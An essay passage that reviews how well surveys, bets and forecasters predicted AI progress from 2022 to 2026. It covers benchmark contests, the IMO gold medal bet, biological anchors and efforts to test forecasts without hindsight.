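A survey from the same weeks, in May and June 2022, allows a partial check on Branwen's impressions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed with 32 disputed statements, and then what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, the published results cover only the 327 who had published at least two papers in the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. They were about 5 percent of the 6,323 people who met that standard.

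The statement about scaling read, "Given resources (i.e., compute and data) that could come to exist this century ..." Only 17 percent of respondents agreed, while on average they had guessed that 47 percent would. This was the largest gap between actual and predicted agreement for any statement in the survey.

The statement covers *any* important problem and only *established existing* techniques, so the 83 percent did not necessarily expect scaling to fail. Somebody who expected larger models to solve nine important problems out of ten had to disagree, as did somebody who expected GPT-3's successors to earn billions but thought one new idea was still missing. The wording favors scaling only by allowing for all the compute that might exist by 2100.

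About 57 percent of respondents agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward artificial general intelligence. Michael and colleagues let respondents define that term themselves. Since 83 percent rejected the strong statement about scaling, at least 40 percent must have both rejected it and seen large models as significant steps, if much the same people answered both questions.

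About half the respondents did predict that scale alone would not be enough. Fifty percent thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning based on linguistic theory, and 51 percent thought the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts. Sixty-one percent expected at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 to draw clearly on the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found this surprising, because even the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to draw on that research. The field had been moving away from it for several years, and these respondents expected the trend to reverse.

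Seventy-two percent of respondents also agreed that the field focused too much on scaling up models, while respondents had guessed that 58 percent would. This is a judgment about priorities, which people could hold for many reasons. Those who agreed were also more likely to think that private companies had too much influence (a correlation of 0.43) and that the carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern (0.38). Nearly three quarters of the respondents worked in universities, which could not afford to train such models. Yet 82 percent expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years, and only 30 percent expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by half in that time. Many apparently disliked the direction of research without expecting it to collapse.

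The survey supports Branwen's remark that opponents of scaling thought they were a minority. They outnumbered its strongest supporters by almost five to one, but the average respondent guessed a nearly even split. Part of the gap may come from the method, because respondents chose among ranges 20 points wide and may have picked the middle one when unsure. Even so, a research manager who judged the field by its public arguments in 2022 would have thought researchers favored scaling much more than they did.

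The sample was not representative. Americans made up 58 percent of it, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association, and more than a third of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter. Respondents in the United States were about twice as likely as those in Europe to think that a model trained only on text could understand language, so the high share of Americans may have made the results more favorable to large models. The large number of academics may have had the opposite effect.

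### Forecasts for 2022

Unlike the survey, a contest begun a year earlier asked for predictions that could soon prove wrong. In the summer of 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, paid the forecasting platform Hypermind to run a competition on four benchmarks. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, tested language models. MATH consists of high school competition problems with written answers, and computer science students solved between 40 and 90 percent of them. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best published score on June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025.

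| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual result | Within the forecasters' 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

A well-calibrated forecaster's 90 percent intervals should miss about one time in ten, but these forecasters' intervals missed two times in four. The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9 percent. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20 percent by June 2022. The best score by then was close to the 52 percent they had forecast for 2025. However, they overestimated progress on altered images.

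The contest paid only about $20 per forecaster for each question, and its website limited how wide a range people could enter, but these faults do not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and no limit on its ranges. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. In August 2021, Steinhardt had written that the contest's forecasts for MATH seemed surprisingly high. He thought most of his colleagues expected even less progress, though they had left no forecasts to confirm this. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he reported that the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

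The paper that introduced MATH found that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale. This turned out to be largely right. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Steinhardt's research group examined why Minerva, the Google model that scored 50.3 percent, had done so well. Google had continued training an existing language model on mathematical writing, keeping the formulas that earlier collections of web text often left out. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). It also solved each problem many times and gave the most common answer, which added almost 17 points, while increasing the model's size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters added only 7.

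The increase in size therefore explains only part of the jump. But the other improvements may have depended on the model already being capable. Voting helps only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, and a very weak model may rarely produce it. Without voting, Minerva would have scored about 33 percent, still far above what the forecasters thought likely.

Much of the surprise on MMLU came from DeepMind's correction of Kaplan's advice. In December 2021, Gopher scored only about three points above the forecast. Three months later, Chinchilla scored more than ten points above it with the same amount of compute. Because this gain came from finding a mistake, even a perfect extrapolation of the trend in compute would have missed it.

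Luck also affected how bad the MATH forecast looked. Google published Minerva's result on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The best earlier published score was apparently still 6.9 percent, so if Google had waited one more day, the official result would have been 6.9 and the forecast of 12.7 would have looked too optimistic, even though the forecasters' judgment would have been no better. Because so much depended on a publication date, the contest is weaker evidence that experts were blind to progress.

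Still, the forecasters made an avoidable mistake. They had good reasons not to expect a jump on MATH in any particular year, but weak reasons for being so sure that none would come. The benchmark was only a few months old, and researchers had tried few methods on it. Steinhardt's group noted that new benchmarks often show huge gains immediately and slower ones later. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing a passage's last word, accuracy had risen from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year of its release. A forecaster who had looked at such cases in 2021 might have kept 13 percent as the best guess but assigned a higher probability to a score like 50 percent. That small chance of a large jump could matter more to an investor than the best guess.

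### The months before ChatGPT

Experts predicted what AI would be able to do no better than they predicted its scores. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed them in 2016 and again in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The 2016 forecasts held up well. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 352 experts had expected AI to be writing high school history essays by about 2023, and only one milestone fell outside their 90 percent intervals, a video game that AI failed to master in time. But Planned Obsolescence reports that experts in the 2022 survey still expected AI to need years before it could write such an essay or answer simple factual questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months, by the blog's own judgment. The 2022 forecasts were worse on these tasks than the 2016 ones, even though the experts had seen GPT-3 and much else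 since 2016.

Demand was even harder to foresee because no benchmark measured it. Branwen's May 2022 essay predicted that the large technology companies would be "too terrified of PR" to give the public direct access to their best models. They would use the models behind the scenes to rank search results or answer questions, and startups would produce the striking applications. The prediction was fairly accurate for the next six months. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its popularity panicked the large companies into competing openly. In a later note, Branwen called the prediction the essay's "most important wrong prediction".

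Branwen also wrote in the note that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had realized how popular ChatGPT would be, and described it as a somewhat improved version of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, with a more convenient web page. If that is right, OpenAI already had most of what made ChatGPT successful and did not know what it was worth. But Branwen gave no source for what OpenAI's staff expected, and wrote the note after the outcome was known. Branwen also excused being wrong by saying that such moments are impossible to predict, which is the kind of explanation Roese and Vohs found people giving for their own failures. Launch plans or messages from November 2022 would be much better evidence of what the staff expected.

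Google's behavior offers some indirect evidence that it did not foresee the demand for ChatGPT. Google had announced PaLM months before ChatGPT appeared. After ChatGPT's success, by Branwen's account, Google's chief executive merged the company's two main AI laboratories and directed them to build a competitor. If Google had foreseen the demand, it would have had a strong reason to move first. However, its managers may have foreseen the demand and still feared, as Branwen had supposed, that a chatbot would embarrass the company by saying something false or offensive.

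nostalgebraist's practical objection from 2020 helps explain why informed people could miss the demand. For an engineer, a few days of preparing labeled examples was a small price for a better system, so a model that worked from a prompt alone had little to offer. But most people cannot train a model at all. A student who wants a paragraph rewritten will not collect hundreds of examples first, and for that student a mediocre answer in ten seconds is better than an excellent system that never gets built. Researchers compared GPT-3 with the best specialized systems, as OpenAI's own paper had encouraged them to, while most of ChatGPT's future users had no specialized system to compare it with.

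## 2023 to 2026: forecasts written in advance and later claims of foresight

After ChatGPT, it was clear that people wanted large language models. If people had forecast badly before 2022 mainly because they doubted scaling, they should have done better once they accepted it. Many more people also began to write down probabilities and dates, so their forecasts can be checked without relying on anyone's memory.

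### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano came out of their 2021 debate disagreeing on one question that events would soon settle, which was whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The olympiad is a contest of six problems for the world's best high school students. Christiano first put the chance below 4 percent, then raised it to 8 percent after looking through past olympiads and noticing that four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent.

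Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms and explained how he would score the result. He counted credit in bits, where one bit is a doubling:

credit = log₂(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the probability the more accurate forecaster gave what happened, and *q* is the probability the other one gave it. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or 1 bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If it did not, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that outcome and he had given it only a slightly higher probability.

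Somebody who trusted the two men equally before the bet, and treated each man's view as a complete theory of AI, would favor Yudkowsky two to one after a gold medal. Christiano first suggested that people should update this way, then agreed with a reader that the shift was too large because neither man had thought very carefully about the question. A single bet like this also provides little evidence on average. Even if 16 percent was exactly right, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits of evidence, so he would have needed about twenty similar bets to gain one bit.

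In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that their experimental models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. But Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely, and Christiano's 8 percent was close to what experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. The experts gave AI an 8.6 percent chance of a gold medal by July 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. By Christiano's formula, he beat the superforecasters by 1.8 bits, a larger margin than his loss to Yudkowsky.

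AI was also lucky that the 2025 problems were easy. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by the American team's coach, who put the five solved problems at 25 or below and the sixth at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems that easy, and a Google system had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before. With the usual two hard problems, the models might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won the bet. He had worried about this in 2022, because the bet gave AI four chances at an easy olympiad. He had separately given AI a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem in any of those years, and in 2025 it failed to. A year later, several systems had perfect scores, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

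Christiano's most useful step was to write down beforehand what he would conclude from a loss, so readers know he didn't choose the lessons to suit the result. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40 percent, and he would take it as a sign that he was too sure of his forecasts in general. He also wrote that it would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had been working on automated proofs.

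### A trend found afterward

Soon after the gold medals, people began to argue that an existing trend had made them predictable. They used the time horizon, a measure from the testing organization METR. A model's 80 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 20 minutes on software tasks when it came out, three months before the olympiad. Laboratories' private models are perhaps six months ahead of their public ones, so by the olympiad they would have been about nine months ahead of o3. If the horizon doubles every three months in mathematics, it would have doubled three times, from 20 minutes to 160. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes for each problem, so a gold medal was not unlikely.

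Skeptics answered that anyone who knows the result can adjust a calculation until it fits, and this one has several adjustable parts. With a doubling time of four months, closer to the figure for software, and no allowance for private models, the horizon reaches only 34 minutes. One skeptic applied the same method to a different starting point, a Google model's score of about 50 percent on the American olympiad in May 2025. Going from 50 to 80 percent takes roughly two doublings, or six months, and only two months remained, so by this calculation AI should have missed the gold medal.

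At least one person said he had used METR's figures to predict the result, and the method deserves some credit if he did. But nobody could have used it to argue against Christiano in 2022, because METR did not publish the trend until 2025.

### Biological anchors

The most detailed forecast from the period just after GPT-3 was a report on AI timelines that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computation performed by a human brain and by all animal brains over evolution. She then estimated how quickly compute was growing and when there would be enough, with a median date in the early 2050s.

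Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He relied on a comparison of actual growth rates with those assumed by Cotra and by Tom Davidson, who had updated her model in 2023. They had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, so they had in effect foreseen the data center boom. But they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that achieve the same result with less compute. They had assumed about 30 percent a year, and the later estimate was 200 percent. Overall, they expected effective compute, which combines growth in chips with better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

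Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold increase. At constant growth rates, the errors have these effects:

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for a trillionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 times | 22 |
| Only the growth of compute corrected | 4.7 times | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
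| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes most of the difference. Cotra could have avoided only part of that error in 2020. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68 percent a year. She used a slower rate because she thought progress on a narrow test would exaggerate progress on a harder goal. Later research found that methods improve faster on hard tasks, where more is left to discover. If she had used the published figure, the trillionfold increase would have taken about 18 years instead of 22, so her adjustment caused less than half of the error, and the rest depended on evidence that did not yet exist.

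She had also written that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. nostalgebraist cited that admission at the time as a reason for distrust, but mainly criticized her assumption about chips. A critic who says today that she should have studied algorithmic progress more, or used a wide range instead of a single number, is therefore repeating a complaint that people could make without knowing the outcome. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now favor.

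Yudkowsky had attacked the whole method, arguing that comparisons with biology had no bearing on when somebody would build such an AI, and that a new approach would probably arrive first. Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date but that no such approach has appeared. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Alexander was too generous to Cotra. They argued that averaging several estimates helps when each is an imperfect measurement of the same thing, but that the evolutionary estimate, which consists mostly of computation by tiny worms, may not measure anything relevant. If so, the highest and lowest estimates cancelled out only by luck. They also argued that a change of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind did arrive in 2024, when developers began to let models compute for much longer before answering.

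The worm objection is convincing, but removing the odd estimates barely changes Cotra's date. The argument about 2024 depends on how large a change must be to count as a new approach, which neither side had defined beforehand. Yudkowsky's prediction was looser than Cotra's, so it was harder to prove wrong.

Both sides also judged Cotra's date before anyone could know whether it was right. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that they gave an 80 percent chance of this happening this century, and a median date of 2050 if it did. That is close to Cotra's original answer. The definition was strict, and the panel has been too cautious before, but the result shows that her date has not yet been proved wrong, although her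 growth rates have.

### The 2025 survey

Forecasts over a single year are easier to score. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them had some experience in the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI's abilities than the public. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results:

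| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
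| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents did well on the tests, with one forecast too high, two too low and two almost exact. Some had an advantage because OpenAI announced much better scores for o3 while the survey was open, and the organizers updated the starting figures. They did worse on revenue. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was already out of date, as the companies had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct figure, and it grew almost fivefold. The respondents predicted roughly what the models would be able to do but, like forecasters before ChatGPT, underestimated how much customers would pay.

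### Todd's scores for 2025 and 2026

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He ranked superforecasters and the public as the most mistaken, and found that AI experts did somewhat better and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What the leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

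Many of the forecasts come from the same expert panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced with 339 members from universities, companies and policy groups. Others come from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers and from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress:

| Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 50% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
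| Expert panel | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Expert panel | 14% on hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro) in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
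| *AI 2027* | Largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The programming result in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is weaker than it looks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven points, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The mathematics results are harder to dismiss. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions each with a $1 million reward, by the end of 2027.

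Todd also found forecasts that held up. Most people expected no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026, and there was none. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue but predicted faster progress than occurred on most other measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at 65 percent of the pace they had described, and they raised that to about 75 percent in July. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, although its dates, taken literally, were too early throughout 2025.

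The AI Digest respondents' forecasts make the panel's misses look less excusable. Early in 2025, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent by the end of that year. Todd, writing in August with more information, expected 32 percent by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. At least one sizable group had therefore publicly and correctly forecast the pace of progress on this test. But its members had volunteered because they already cared about fast AI progress, and a panel member had no particular reason in 2025 to expect their forecasts to be more accurate.

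### One surprise or many mistakes

If twenty forecasts are independent and each is equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that all twenty are too low is less than one in a million. Anyone who saw that would conclude that the forecasters were biased. But forecasts about AI are not independent. If a new training method suddenly makes models better at reasoning, scores in mathematics, programming and science all rise together, and a forecaster who missed the method misses everything. Statisticians allow for this with the effective number of observations:

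*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of forecasts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With twenty forecasts and a correlation of 0.8, *n*ₑ is about 1.2, so twenty misses are only slightly stronger evidence than one. With a correlation of 0.2, they count as about four independent misses. Testing the same models more times in the same year adds little evidence.

Todd describes two errors in his own forecasts, one that was reasonable at the time and one that he could have avoided. In early 2025, progress had been faster for about a year, and he could not tell whether that would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and all of his early forecasts were too low. They would all have been too high if the old trend had returned. His avoidable error was to treat a gain of two points on a test as equally large anywhere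 on the scale. Going from 2 to 4 percent roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, as does going from 10 to 20 percent. Todd could have corrected this in 2025 without knowing the future, and he says his forecasts improved once he did.

A bias should show up again in later forecasts, after people have had time to learn from the first surprise. The expert panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are a fair test. In April and May 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters expected 3.5, and the public expected 3. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the old trend, although the faster trend was by then two years old. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A doubling every four months would have given 6.4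 hours by December, and Todd had forecast 6. This is hard to describe as a surprise, since the experts could see the recent trend and predicted that it would slow down.

The errors also recur across unrelated events. Forecasters in the 2021 benchmark contest missed the improvements in method behind Minerva and Chinchilla, Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, and the forecasters of 2025 underestimated the gains from longer reasoning. In each case, people extrapolated compute fairly well but allowed too little for improvements that nobody had yet made. A forecaster can correct for that by looking up how much such improvements have added in the past, without guessing what the next one will be.

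Other evidence suggests that forecasters did not underestimate all new technology, or AI at all times. In the 2022 tournament, the same people who underestimated AI overestimated green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The Asterisk review of the 2016 expert survey found no general underestimate of AI, though a permanent bias should have produced one.

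Cotra's forecasts for 2026 suggest that the surprise was mostly in mathematics and software. In January she named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by December, and five harder ones with about a 20 percent chance. When she scored them in Planned Obsolescence in August, mathematics was far ahead of her expectations, games were somewhat ahead, and video was roughly on schedule. AI was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. By her count, AI had probably done three of the five easier tasks and might have done one of the harder five, writing a publishable mathematics paper. Her probabilities implied that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so she may finish the year well calibrated even though she felt that progress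 had been faster than she forecast.

Whichever direction people's forecasts err in, their ranges can also be too narrow. Carlini (2025) asked visitors to his website for ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever happened. He found the same overconfidence on every question. A forecaster who keeps a low best guess but widens the range loses little if progress is slow and is much less wrong if it is fast.

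This bias slightly weakens the defense of the people who turned down scaling before 2020. If experts underestimate AI even when the trend is on a public graph, some of the caution of 2018 probably came from the same habit rather than from the evidence. But forecasters most often underestimated improvements in methods. An investor in 2018 who had allowed generously for such improvements would have had a reason to fund AI research in general, but no particular reason to prefer larger language models.

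### Claims that scaling had stalled

People can also come to see a failure as inevitable before it has happened. In late 2024, many commentators decided that larger models had stopped bringing worthwhile gains. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it disappointed many users, and some took this as proof that the skeptics had been right all along. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They cautioned that readers who had adopted this view because of GPT-5 may have misunderstood it.

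Progress continued over the following year, although some people had expected it to stop. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent in September 2026. That month OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had been one of the few to predict such progress in mathematics, in July 2025. Todd recalls that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

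However, this does not show that scaling alone was still producing the same gains as before. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 had used very roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last, while GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4, so its modest improvement was a poor test of what another hundredfold increase would bring. Much of the later progress came from training models to reason step by step and letting them use more compute on each answer, which was a considerable change of method. A person who said in 2024 that the returns to enlarging models alone were diminishing may have been right, but anyone who inferred from this that AI would stop improving was wrong.

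Forecasts given as probabilities hold up better in hindsight than flat predictions. Murphy and colleagues report that in the panel's first surveys, in mid-2025, the average expert gave a 28 percent chance that AI would stay close to its mid-2025 abilities until 2030. Events since then have counted heavily against that scenario, but an expert who gave it 28 percent still considered greater progress more likely.

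### Testing predictability without hindsight

Nobody can collect new forecasts from 2018, and almost no adult is still unaware that language models succeeded. A language model could in principle stand in for an unaware person, because its training text stops at a certain date. Researchers can ask it about events after that date and compare its answers with what happened.

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and scored them with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the olympiad question, Yudkowsky's 16 percent gives (0.16 − 1)², or 0.71, and Christiano's 8 percent gives 0.85. The best models appeared to beat the average of the site's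 users but did clearly worse than a group of expert forecasters.

The model may have seen the answer. A web page from 2018 may contain a paragraph that somebody added in 2023, and a search tool may rank an old article highly because its subject later became famous. Even a small leak can be mistaken for skill. A forecaster who says 50 percent to everything has a Brier score of 0.25. If one answer in five leaks and the forecaster gets those exactly right, the score improves to 0.20, even though the forecaster has no ability to predict.

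Karger, Bastani and colleagues designed ForecastBench to ask about events that have not happened yet, so neither a model nor a person can have read the answer. By 2026 several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving and answered newer questions. Good Judgment employs superforecasters and so has an interest in the result, but its objection is sound. The comparison relies on a statistical adjustment between different sets of questions, and that adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

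Testing whether the returns to scaling were foreseeable in 2018 would require a capable model trained only on text written before 2019. Researchers could give it the Baidu scaling results, the GPT-1 and BERT papers and chip prices, and ask how likely it was that a model 1,000 times larger would be useful. Even if the training data contained no later text, the question itself would give the model a clue, since nobody would single out language models unless they had turned out to matter. The researchers would have to ask the same question about driverless cars, automated network design, game-playing programs and dozens of other projects of the time, and see whether language models ranked near the top.

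The model would also have to be good at predicting experiments, and in the test on unfinished training runs described above, even the best language models predicted rewards much less accurately than loss. A low estimate from a model trained on text up to 2018 might therefore show only that the model was a poor forecaster. A high estimate would mean that the published evidence already favored language models, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data and the model did not give equally high chances to the projects that failed.
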